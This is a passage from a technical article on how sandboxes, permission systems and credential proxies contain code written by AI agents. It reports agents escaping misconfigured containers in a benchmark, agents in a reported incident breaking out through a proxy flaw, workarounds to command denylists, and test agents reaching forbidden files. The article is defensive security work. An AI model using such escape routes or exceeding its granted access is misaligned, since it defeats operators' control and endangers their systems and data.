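If the connection failed instead, the error message may be the same whether or not the fourth request reached the server. If the request did arrive and only the reply was lost, the first attempt sent four invoices, and running the code again would bring the total to nine, with four duplicates.

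The recovery rates above don't measure how often this happens. Both teams recorded whether the agent got past an error, so a repair that sent three customers a second invoice could still count as a recovery.

Changes to variables survive an error as well. When the sales program failed, `total` already held the sum of the rows before the one with the comma. Running the whole program again was safe because its third line resets `total` to zero. If the model had sent only the corrected loop, the loop would have counted the early rows twice. With the invoices, by contrast, repeating the whole program causes the duplicates. The model therefore has to work out what each line has already done before it decides which lines to repeat.

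The simplest precaution is to check the current state before trying again. For example, the agent can look up which invoices the billing system has received or which files exist. This requires a system that the agent can query and that shows recent changes promptly.

It is better still if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to €10 is idempotent, but raising it by 10% is not. Some online services let a program attach a unique identifier to each request and ignore a second request with the same one. The identifier must stay the same when the code runs again, so the invoice number would work, but a random number generated on each run would not.

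If the service offers no such protection, the code can keep its own record. Here an earlier code action has created an empty set called `sent`:

```python
for customer in customers:
    if customer in sent:        # already done
        continue
    send_invoice(customer)
    sent.add(customer)
```

When the model runs this again, the loop skips the first three customers. The record disappears if the kernel dies, so saving it in a file is safer. A failure in the short gap between sending an invoice and recording it still leads to a duplicate.

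Starting a fresh kernel fixes problems caused by leftover variables. It is also a good final test of a program, because code that relies on something from an earlier failed attempt will usually fail there. But a reset does not cancel invoices that were already sent, and if the record of them was only in memory, the reset erases it, so an agent should check what it has sent before it resets the kernel. A reset also won't restore a file that the failed code overwrote or deleted, and the operator will need a copy from before the run.

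## What a sandbox isolates and what it leaves open

Running the kernel in a sandbox limits the damage a faulty program can do, which is why DynaSaur's designers recommend a container for evaluation. A stronger claim is that a sandbox makes open access safe. On this view, the agent can write any program and touch anything it finds, because it will find only what the operator put there. The argument needs four premises:

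- the code affects only what is inside the boundary, or what the boundary lets through;
- the boundary holds;
- nothing inside is worth stealing or destroying;
- nothing the boundary lets through can do serious harm.

How much can be stolen, and how much harm a permitted connection can do, depend on the files, passwords and connections the operator supplies. The type of sandbox matters more for whether the effects of the agent's code stay inside and whether the boundary holds.

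A sandbox is attractive mainly because its protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well. According to *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, a sandboxed process can reach only what the sandbox's rules allow, whatever instructions it receives. This matters for code actions because usually nobody reads the program before it runs.

### Six kinds of boundary

To open a file or contact a server, a Python program has to send a request, known as a system call, to the operating system's kernel. Sandboxes intervene at different points on this path, so they differ in how much the code still shares with the host.

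A restricted Python interpreter checks the program's operations and blocks any that its rules don't allow. It usually runs in an ordinary process under the user's account. If the code gets around the checks, only the account's permissions limit what it can do.

In an operating-system sandbox, the host's kernel applies extra rules to a process, such as allowing it to write only in one folder. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux work this way. The rules also cover any program the process starts. The code can still see the user's real files unless the rules exclude them.

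A container gives a process its own view of the machine, with separate files, a separate list of running programs and separate network connections. It can also limit memory and processor time. Its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may offer a way out. (On a Mac or a Windows computer, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, and they share that machine's kernel.)

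A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which intercepts the code's system calls and handles most of them itself. gVisor makes far fewer kinds of calls to the real kernel, so the code can reach fewer of that kernel's flaws. Some software runs more slowly on gVisor, and some doesn't run at all because gVisor doesn't reproduce everything Linux does.

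A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Code that exploits a flaw in that kernel can take over only the virtual machine, and needs a second flaw, usually in the hypervisor, to break into the host. Firecracker and Kata Containers are common ways to run code in a microVM.

Python can also run in WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that web browsers can execute. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding software gives it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes an application in which a model writes Python to draw a chart. The server sends the code to the user's browser together with Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, and the browser runs it. Harmful code therefore never runs on the server, and the browser's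 sandbox limits what it can do to the user. However, code running in Pyodide cannot start other programs on the computer, so this approach would suit an agent like DynaSaur badly.

| Boundary | What restricts the code | What it still shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python interpreter | Checks on Python operations | Account, files and kernel | Many packages and features are unavailable |
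| Operating-system sandbox | Rules in the host's kernel | Kernel, and all files the rules allow | Someone has to write the right rules |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | Kernel | Someone has to prepare and update the environment |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel | Kernel, through fewer kinds of calls | Some software is slower or fails |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel, and a hypervisor | Hypervisor and hardware | More memory and more work to set up |
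| Python in WebAssembly | Separate memory and a fixed set of functions | The browser or other program that runs it | No other programs, and some packages don't work |

An operator can add a shared folder or a network connection to any type of sandbox, and the code inside can then use it as freely in a microVM as in a container.

The largest AI providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers because they are fast and compatible with most programs. NVIDIA says microVMs take a lot of computing resources and engineering time. They can start quickly, though. Blaxel, which rents out sandboxes, can wake a hibernating virtual machine in under 25 milliseconds, according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*.

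### A complete environment in a container

OpenHands, an open-source platform for agents that develop software, lets an agent keep much of its freedom inside a container. Its default agent follows the CodeAct design. The platform starts a Docker container for each session, where a small server controls a Linux command line, an IPython server and a Chromium browser (Wang, Li et al., 2024).

The loop works much like DynaSaur's, and the model can likewise write any program. It can install packages, change system settings or delete system files. The user can undo all of this by discarding the container and starting another.

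The container does not isolate the user's own project. OpenHands mounts a folder of the user's choice into the container, where the agent can change the files even though they are stored on the user's disk. If the model writes a command to clear temporary files and gets the path wrong, the user loses nothing of value when the path leads to the container's system folders. But if it leads to the mounted folder, the command deletes the user's real files, even though the container is working as designed.

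Wang and colleagues call the container "securely isolated", which fairly describes the container's own system but not the mounted folder or the websites that the browser can reach. A form that the agent submits from inside the container still goes to a real website.

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that the platform's first version came to support several environments, including Docker on a user's own machine and, for production use, Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines.

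OpenHands keeps the agent's main software outside the container and sends in only the actions. An operator can also put the whole agent inside. An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* recommends this for groups of agents that work together in E2B, another commercial sandbox service. In its example, the operator passes an access token into the sandbox so that the agents can call their model. What the operator runs inside the sandbox therefore affects how much can be stolen from it.

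### Filters on Python code

Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building agents that act by writing code, comes with a restricted interpreter. The interpreter turns the model's code into a tree of operations and executes them one at a time. According to *Secure code execution*, the code can import only packages on an approved list. The interpreter stops after a maximum number of operations, so a loop cannot run forever, and it raises an error for any operation its developers have not defined.

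By default, the agent's code can import eleven modules, according to *Autonomous AI Agents* by Williams (2025) of the security company NCC Group. These include modules for mathematics, dates, random numbers and text patterns. If the code tries to import `subprocess`, which starts other programs, the interpreter blocks the import and the agent gets an error message.

A list of allowed packages is less restrictive than it looks. A harmless package may have loaded a dangerous one for its own use, and code that can use the harmless package may be able to reach the dangerous one through it. Hugging Face tried to prevent this by blocking names that match certain patterns, but that helps only with the routes its developers thought of.

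Common data analysis packages are a more basic problem, because reading and writing files is part of what they do. DynaSaur solved its puzzle with coloured cells by opening a spreadsheet with openpyxl. To allow this in smolagents, the operator would have to add openpyxl to the list of allowed imports, which would also let the code open and overwrite other spreadsheets. Williams found that Hugging Face's course on agents, which had over 100,000 sign-ups, added pandas and numpy to the list without a warning. Without exploiting a flaw in the interpreter, he used the course's settings to get a test agent to read and write files on disk, though not every time.

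The interpreter has also had flaws. In July 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) described one in version 1.14.0 that let attackers run any code on the host, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. In March 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that the fix for a different flaw was incomplete. INCIBE lists this problem as medium on one version of the standard severity scale and low on the newest.

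Better programming would remove individual flaws, but a filter of this kind would still have to predict from the code what the code will do. The operating system doesn't need to predict this, because whichever package the code uses to open a file on the disk, the request reaches the kernel as a system call, which the kernel can refuse. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that a filter in the agent's software cannot monitor what happens once the code has started another program. Rules in the operating system apply to that program too.

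Some designs depend even more on the interpreter. *Towards a copilot in BIM authoring tool* (Du, Nousias and Borrmann, 2024) describes an assistant for Vectorworks, a program for designing buildings. Its interpreter, which extends one from Hugging Face, lets the code import Python's entire standard library. This library includes modules that can delete files and start programs, so safety depends on the interpreter's other limits on file and network operations. The risk is probably modest while a designer asks for walls and roofs and the model calls ready-made functions, but it would be greater if the assistant also read documents from strangers.

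Hugging Face now says that its interpreter "is not a security sandbox". Its older documentation called the interpreter a first layer of security that was "certainly not watertight", and advised cautious users to run the code elsewhere. For untrusted code, Hugging Face offers Docker and the commercial services E2B, Modal and Blaxel. The Docker option runs a Jupyter kernel in a container, so the agent gets ordinary Python again. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* also warns that "no solution will be 100% safe".

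This is a good reply to anyone who judges smolagents by its interpreter alone, but it is less helpful to a beginner who copies the course's example and never reads the security page. The older documentation also says that agents run code in the user's own environment by default. Hugging Face reports that it had used the interpreter for a range of purposes without seeing any damage, which offers some reassurance about accidents but not about code written to escape the interpreter.

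Williams would keep the default list and write a separate tool, with its own limits, for each outside service the agent needs. He recommends the interpreter for development and a container or remote sandbox for production. His approach reduces the risk, but it also brings back much of the fixed set of tools that code actions were meant to replace. An operator who wants the agent to use any package it needs is better off giving it ordinary Python with stronger isolation.

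### Files that leave the sandbox

Even if the sandbox works perfectly, code inside it can affect the host through the files it produces. Suppose an agent in a container writes a script to tidy a folder of sales reports and saves it in the mounted project folder. The user later runs the script on her own laptop, where it has all her permissions. If the script contains a mistake, it can delete files that the agent could never have reached from the container.

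In that example, the user knows that she is running a program. But programmers' tools often run code from a project automatically, because project files can contain instructions for building, testing or checking the software. A code editor may read such a file as soon as someone opens the folder. If the editor runs outside the sandbox and an agent inside it can write the file, the agent can make code run on the host without breaking any rule.

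*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports weaknesses of this general kind in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The developers have fixed five of the seven published findings. Google downgraded the other two, both in Antigravity, because it considered them difficult to exploit. For example, an attacker would have to persuade the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions.

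In most of the cases, the agent wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe. In one, the agent could contact a powerful service on the host, which then acted on its behalf. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors these hand-offs, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. The developers' fixes are good evidence that the problem is real, but seven chosen examples don't show how common it is.

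A result returned from a sandbox can be dangerous, depending on how the host loads it. Python's pickle format stores objects such as tables, but a pickle file can also contain instructions that run when a program loads it. A host that loads pickle files from a sandbox therefore lets the sandboxed code run instructions on the host. For this reason, Hugging Face's remote executors return results as JSON by default, and the company warns users in its documentation to allow pickle only if they fully trust the environment that runs the code.

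DynaSaur's library poses a similar problem over a longer period. A function the agent wrote for one task in a closed container might run months later in a session with different sandbox restrictions and a network connection, where it may no longer be harmless.

The claim that code affects only what is inside the boundary or what the boundary lets through is defensible if every file that leaves counts as let through. But to claim that nothing let through can do serious harm, an operator then has to account for every program that may ever open one of those files. A cautious operator can reduce the number of such programs. NVIDIA advises that an agent should never be able to change configuration files, even with the user's approval in the editor, and that only the user should edit them, by hand. Cohen and colleagues would also run helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Both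 measures can get in the way of ordinary work. Setting up a project's tests, for example, often means editing a configuration file.

### When the boundary itself fails

A boundary can fail because of a flaw in the software that enforces it. A flaw in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, let a specially made container reach the host's files until developers fixed it in January 2024. That flaw had nothing to do with agents, but Rashidi (2026) points out in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that agent sandboxes inherit such weaknesses when they use the same software.

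Protection can also start too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before working in it, but Rashidi describes a flaw in versions before 1.0.111 that in some cases let the program run the project's code before users had answered.

At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays security researchers for new flaws, participants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only made the model say something forbidden or required the user to turn off the permission system, so the results apply to the products in ordinary use. The flaws varied, and the developers already knew about some of them.

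A sandbox can also fail because it is configured incorrectly. Marchand and colleagues tested models in containers with known weaknesses added on purpose. Leading models could often escape through common configuration mistakes but not through the hardest flaws, until a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the benchmark. Operators should therefore not count on a capable model missing a mistake.

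Security companies disagree about how much protection a container gives. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code* says containers are not security boundaries because they share the host's kernel. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the company's attacking agents has yet escaped from its sandboxes, which have seven independent layers of control. But CrowdStrike is judging its own product, and the lack of escapes means little without the number and difficulty of the attempts.

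The danger depends on what the code is meant to do, so Pillar's rule is too sweeping. A patched container with sensible settings will confine most accidents, such as a wrong path or a badly written loop, to the container and its mounted folders, because such code isn't written to exploit kernel flaws. The case for a microVM is much stronger when the code may come from an attacker, or when a capable model may look for a way around an obstacle.

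A microVM has weaknesses, including possible hypervisor flaws and configuration mistakes. It also cannot protect the host from a file that the user copies out and runs there. For most operators, such a file seems more likely to cause harm than an unknown flaw in Firecracker.

### What the July 2026 review found

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents' code, published between 2023 and 2026, with 31 of them from 2025 or 2026. He sorted them into 17 categories, such as isolation, access control and network limits, and looked for questions that none of the categories covered.

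One review found no paper that had compared isolation with access control on the same test. Isolation puts a boundary around everything the code does. Access control decides on each action separately, for instance by giving the agent a permission that expires when a subtask ends. The review covers five papers on isolation and six on access control, and each evaluates its own design in its own way. An operator with time to set up only one cannot learn from these papers which would stop more attacks, or whether using both would be much better than using either alone.

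The comparison is a little less neat than Rashidi suggests, because not all five isolation papers are mainly about confinement. He says one is about how a person can take over from an agent, and another is about how to save and restore a sandbox within milliseconds.

Chen and Lin studied denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent may not run. They collected 1,709 real lists from GitHub, had a language model suggest ways around them, and tested those workarounds in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of workaround.

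These percentages apply to lists of forbidden commands, not to containers or microVMs. They also don't transfer directly to smolagents, which allows only listed imports. But they support the view that an operator should not rely on recognising dangerous code. Rashidi complains that none of the papers on isolation or access control had tested its own design against these workarounds, which would take little effort.

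He also found that the enforcement systems he reviewed all depend on someone having written the right rules. Their developers test whether the system applies a rule, not whether a busy programmer has allowed too much. This may be the most important gap in practice, since a microVM enforces a careless rule as reliably as a good one. Permission systems also aren't designed to stop actions that the rules allow but the user never asked for.

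Even if an agent follows the advice to check the current state before repeating a failed action, files and web pages can change between the check and the action. Researchers have studied this problem in agents, and have separately studied tools whose behaviour changes after an agent has approved them. Rashidi sees both as the same mistake, in which software checks something once and goes on trusting it. In one study, a combination of countermeasures reduced the share of runs with such errors only from 12% to 8%.

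The review is a useful survey of the field, but Rashidi did not test any sandboxes. He checked that the papers exist and make the claims he attributes to them, but did not repeat their experiments. He describes his search as incomplete, and eight of his categories contain a single paper. One of the missing comparisons may already exist in work he did not find.

### Scoring a sandbox by layer

In the absence of shared tests, a buyer can at least ask the same questions about every product. georgebuilds' *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, scores sandboxes on seven layers:

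1. separation of the code from the host;
2. limits on memory, processor time and other resources;
3. access to files;
4. access to the network;
5. protection of passwords and other credentials;
6. control over destructive or unauthorised actions;
7. records of what the agent did.

Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no protection, and 1 means a restriction that the code can ignore, such as a setting that specifies which server programs should send their traffic through. At 2, software outside the code's control enforces the restriction, but an operator could change it. At 3, the operating system's kernel enforces the restriction and the process cannot undo it. A 4 means the thing to be protected doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as when a virtual machine has no network device.

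A second score measures how finely an operator can adjust the control. A score of 0 means there is no control, 1 means an on-off switch, 2 means a list of what to allow or block, and 3 means separate rules for each resource. Labels show which systems the product runs on.

The taxonomy also links layers to particular threats. As TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains, a set-up counts as protected against data theft only if it scores at least 2 on files, network and credentials. A microVM with an unrestricted internet connection would fail this test, however well it separated the code from the host. Linking layers to threats is probably the most useful part of the taxonomy, because sellers tend to describe a sandbox by its strongest layer.

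A combination of products is given the highest score that any of them has on each layer. This can overrate a set-up, because a strong network filter helps only if all the agent's traffic passes through it. For example, a filter on the agent's web-search tool doesn't block a connection that a Python program opens itself.

The scores need checking because the project has rated nearly all of its 26 products from their documentation, not from hands-on tests. It does supply a program for users to test a sandbox themselves. In the TechRadar opinion piece, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, points out two omissions. The taxonomy doesn't cover what happens after a boundary fails, such as shutting the agent down or replacing stolen passwords. It also scores whether a system keeps records, but not how quickly anyone notices a problem in them.

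The article then tries to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had described the environment as highly isolated without explaining how, and had published nothing about its limits on files or resources. The network probably deserved a 2, since the only permitted exit was a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. The article argues that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. That may be true, but the agents exploited an unknown flaw rather than a configuration mistake, and the article acknowledges that too little information is public to score most of the layers.

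A sensible design combines controls that fail in different ways. In one set-up from Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), an agent runs inside OpenShell, which applies rules to what the agent does, and OpenShell runs inside a Kata microVM, which gives it a separate kernel. Red Hat also ran an agent in an ordinary container for comparison. To test whether an attacker could steal secrets, it placed a server nearby that recorded every attempt to send it data. A separate kernel alone would not prevent such theft, because a program that is allowed to contact a server can send it a password without escaping the sandbox.

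## Which files, credentials and network addresses the code can use

A sandbox would need few other protections if it contained nothing worth stealing or destroying. That is easy to arrange for a program like the one that checked a table for commutativity, because its kernel needs only the table. But most jobs people give to agents require access to something worth protecting. An agent that summarises sales needs the sales records, and if it also files the summary, it needs a network connection and usually a password. The task is impossible without these, but the operator can limit what else the code can use.

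### Authority that comes with the account

When a program runs `open("sales.csv")`, it supplies only a file name and relies on its user account for permission to read the file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority, meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone entitled to pass.

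Ambient authority is convenient because programmers don't have to think about credentials for ordinary files. It also lets code in an IPython kernel open a private key as easily as a spreadsheet.

The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle is useful even where nobody expects an attack. When a privilege is misused, there are also fewer programs to investigate.

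The principle is hard to apply to an agent like DynaSaur because nobody knows at the start what the job will require. The agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another package or website, whereas a payroll program opens the same files every month. An operator who wants to avoid failures will tend to grant all the access that any step might need, and the agent then has that access throughout the task.

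Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend starting from no access and listing what to permit, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an operator forgets to allow a website, the task fails and someone notices, whereas a failure to block one may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, not only the first. They offer these principles as warnings of likely trouble, not as absolute rules.

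### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

A program can misuse its authority even when its code has no obvious fault. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, permission to write in a system folder so that it could collect statistics there. The same folder held the billing records.

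Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in that file's folder, so the operating system opened the file and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the folder permission, and could not specify which one to use. He called the compiler a confused deputy. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the folder's other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole folder would have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

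Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a reference to the billing file, and the user did not have one.

An agent is also a deputy, because its code uses the authority of the person who started it, but the code often takes file names and addresses from documents and web pages that other people wrote. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will create large numbers of such deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

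Python can already do something similar, because a program can receive an open file instead of a file name. Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files, nearly equivalent to capabilities. But giving a kernel an open file achieves little if its code can still open any other file by name, so the operator first has to remove this ambient authority.

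### What a kernel inherits

A kernel that a user starts from her own account initially has access to nearly all the files, credentials and network addresses that she can use. A container starts with access to much less, but operators add folders, passwords and connections so that the agent can do its work.

| What the kernel may inherit | What code can do with it |
|---|---|
| Folders | Read, change or delete files, or add files that other programs later run |
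| Environment variables, the named settings a process receives when it starts | Read any passwords or access tokens among them |
| Key files, such as those for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers | Copy the keys, or log in to those computers |
| Cloud credentials | Read stored data, rent machines or delete databases, depending on the account's rights |
| Logged-in web sessions | Act on a website as the user, without a password |
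| The internal network | Contact databases and administration pages that outsiders cannot reach, some of which may ask for no password |

Mounting only the project folder doesn't necessarily keep credentials out of the sandbox because, as NVIDIA points out, developers often store access tokens in a file inside the project. Cloud credentials can be even harder to exclude, because on many rented servers any program can request temporary ones from an address inside the provider's network. The operator then has to block that address or give the server an account with few rights.

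Developers often store tokens in environment variables to keep them out of the source code. In a kernel, the model may print these variables while debugging a failed login. The token then becomes part of the observation and goes to the company that runs the model. Anthropic notes that isolation does not change what an agent sends to the model.

### Ten lines under two sets of permissions

Suppose an agent writes this program to read a table of sales and send a summary to a reporting service:

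```python
import csv, os, requests
with open("sales.csv") as f:
    rows = list(csv.DictReader(f))
amounts = [float(row["amount"]) for row in rows]
summary = {"sales": len(rows), "total": sum(amounts)}
url = os.environ["REPORT_URL"]
token = os.environ["REPORT_TOKEN"]
headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}
reply = requests.post(url, json=summary, headers=headers)
reply.raise_for_status()
```

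The program takes the service's address and access token from environment variables. Its last line raises an error if the service rejects the report.

The code runs with full authority in the kernel of an analyst's account, so it can use all her files and any server her laptop can reach. The token lets it read and delete old reports as well as add new ones.

With a narrow grant, the same ten lines run in a container that holds a read-only copy of `sales.csv` and none of her other files. `REPORT_URL` points to a proxy outside the container, the only address the code can reach. `REPORT_TOKEN` contains a placeholder. The proxy accepts only new reports, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to the service.

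The program does the same thing in both cases unless the model gets a line wrong or writes one that it should not.

| What the code does instead | Full authority | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Opens `sales.csv` for writing | The sales records are lost | Python raises an error and the file survives |
| Opens an SSH key | It gets the key | The file does not exist in the container |
| Sends the report to another server | That server receives the summary and the token | The connection fails |
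| Asks the service to delete old reports | The service deletes them | The proxy refuses |
| Sends `rows` instead of `summary` | The service receives every sale in detail | The same, unless the proxy checks the content |
| Reads `1.200` as 1.2 | The service receives a wrong total | The same |

The narrow grant leaves almost nothing worth stealing in the sandbox except what the task needs. The code still has the sales records and a permitted way to send them out. Correct permissions also provide no way to detect a wrong total.

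Giving the code such narrow access also causes failures. If some of the sales are in dollars, the code can't look up an exchange rate. If the table turns out to be an Excel file, the code can't download openpyxl to read it. It can't compare the total with last year's table, which is in another folder, or correct a misspelt name in the original table. An operator can provide for each of these cases, but only after thinking of it or seeing a task fail.

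### Limits on files and passwords

The restrictions in the example don't limit which Python programs the model can write. The file stays read-only whichever package the code uses. If the agent has to produce files, the operator can give it an empty folder for them, and the user can inspect the results before copying anything back.

Read-only access does not keep data secret. The operator can reduce what could leak by removing information before the agent starts. The sales program needs the amounts but not the customers' names, so the operator could delete the names column from the copy.

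*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating this step. In their design, a permanent agent stores the user's personal information, and a temporary agent deals with outside services. A filter gives the temporary agent only the data it needs for one task, and the system ends that agent when the task is finished. The filter learns from the results of earlier tasks, so it may sometimes release too much or too little data. A second filter with fixed rules checks what the temporary agent exchanges with the outside world.

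Passwords can often stay outside the sandbox. According to InfoQ (2025), the web version of Claude Code does this for Git. The sandbox contains a special credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. When the agent sends changes to GitHub, the proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the changes go to the agreed branch. It then adds the real token and forwards the request.

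When a proxy adds a token to requests from the sandbox, the code there can use the token but cannot copy it. The code can still do harm if the proxy's checks are loose. A proxy that adds the token to every request gives the code all the token's rights throughout the session, so the token should also have few rights.

### Network rules and approved sites

Restrictions on files and the network depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, and an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

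The safest rule is to block all outbound network traffic. If the task needs the web, the operator can instead permit a short list of addresses, called an allowlist. The restrictions should also cover name lookups, because code can use them to send data out. A lookup sends a site's name to a name server to get its numerical address, and the name can contain data. NVIDIA therefore recommends restricting lookups to trusted name servers.

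An allowlist limits which addresses the code can connect to, but not what the services at those addresses will do for it. Many services host accounts for the general public, so a rule that lets the code reach the operator's account may also let it upload files to a stranger's. Other services fetch web pages, forward messages or run programs on request, and code in the sandbox may use them to reach addresses that the allowlist blocks. Allowing a site that distributes Python packages gives the code access to software written by thousands of people.

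According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the name of the requested site and does not decrypt the traffic. It therefore can't distinguish downloading a public file from uploading a private one. A proxy like the one for GitHub can be more precise, but someone has to write rules for each service, and the proxy has to be able to read the requests in encrypted traffic.

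### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Even when an agent needs a permission, it may need it for only a few steps. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a way to withdraw such permissions during a task. The system, Portico, sits between a coding agent's model and its tools.

Before the task begins, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what ends each temporary permission and what it may never do. In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program and update a second file to match. It starts with access to only the first file and the related tests. When it requests the second file, Portico checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that permits particular operations on that file. After the tests pass, Portico cancels the handle.

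The agent still has the file's name but cannot open the file through Portico without a new grant. Portico also runs the tests itself, so the model can't extend or end a permission by reporting a step as complete.

For comparison, Santos-Grueiro ran a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. Whenever the agent tried to reuse a file after its permission to do so should have ended, Portico refused and the other version allowed it. In six further cases, the model was told to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter Git's data or contact a server. Portico blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them all.

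These results confirm that Portico works as designed, but a system that never cancels permissions would inevitably accept old ones. The results do not measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, no agent broke its contract, even with full access.

Another group of tests gives a better idea of the drawbacks, using 37 coding tasks in which the agent often needed access beyond its initial permissions. Santos-Grueiro ran each task five times with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model.

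| Set-up | Runs that completed the task | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed allowlist of tools and paths | 97% | 92% |
| Sandbox with broad rules | 97% | 91% |
| Portico, initial permissions only | 21% | 100% |
| Portico, with temporary permissions | 87% | 100% |

A strict starting set of permissions was nearly useless by itself, but temporary permissions restored most of the lost capability. The full system completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the fixed allowlist. The same contracts set the limits and scored the runs, so the 100% figures show only that Portico followed the contracts, and whether the contracts were right remains untested.

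In 17 other scenarios, Santos-Grueiro placed forbidden resources where the agent could easily access them. The agent broke the contract in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with the fixed allowlist and in 86% with the broad sandbox. Neither restriction helped much, because neither distinguished files the task needed from files it didn't. The agent committed no violations under Portico, again as judged by Portico's own contracts.

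He also tested whether an agent tries fewer forbidden actions when it sees fewer options. In one group of tests, Portico blocked 67 attempts, compared with 84 when the model saw a broad list of possible actions under the same rules. In a smaller group, there were more attempts with Portico (48) than with the broad list (39), so the question remains open.

Portico would not work unchanged for an agent like DynaSaur. It controls requests that pass through known tools, and its guarantees don't cover code that opens files or connections any other way. Santos-Grueiro lists notebooks among the settings he has not tested. An operator could use the same idea with an IPython kernel by changing the sandbox's file and network rules during the run. However, once the code has read `sales.csv` into `rows`, the data stays in memory even after the operator withdraws access to the file. A file that is already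 open may also stay readable, since Unix systems normally check permission only when a program opens it.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a related dilemma in 1975. An owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it may disrupt that person's work, but waiting until they finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive.

### A vendor's minimum and a product's defaults

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for agents that run code:

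- block network access to arbitrary sites;
- block writing outside the folder in which the agent works;
- block changes to configuration files, wherever they are.

The list is a vendor's expert judgement based on its testers' experience with attacks, not a measured ranking. Blocking the agent from reading files outside its folder is only a recommendation, so an operator who adopts just the minimum may leave SSH keys readable. The network rules then have to stop code from sending the keys out.

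NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment variables and clearing sandboxes regularly, so that code and passwords do not build up in them. It wants the user to approve each action that needs an exception to the isolation rules, but warns that people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading them. A short allowlist reduces the number of requests, so the user has more reason to take each one seriously.

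The default settings of Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands are close to NVIDIA's minimum. Once a user turns the sandbox on, commands can write only in the working folder. No website is approved in advance, so Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a command needs a new one. The same limits apply to any Python program that a command starts. But unless the user blocks access, commands can read almost the whole computer, including the places where SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials are usually stored.

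Two other defaults favour convenience. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. This fails Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, because a missing software package removes the protection without stopping the work. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may propose running it again outside, which requires approval under the normal permission rules. An organisation can turn off both behaviours.

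According to InfoQ, the web version of Claude Code runs on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and its internet access depends on the user's settings. Judging the risk therefore requires knowing which version of Claude Code is in use and how it is set up.

### The cost of restrictions

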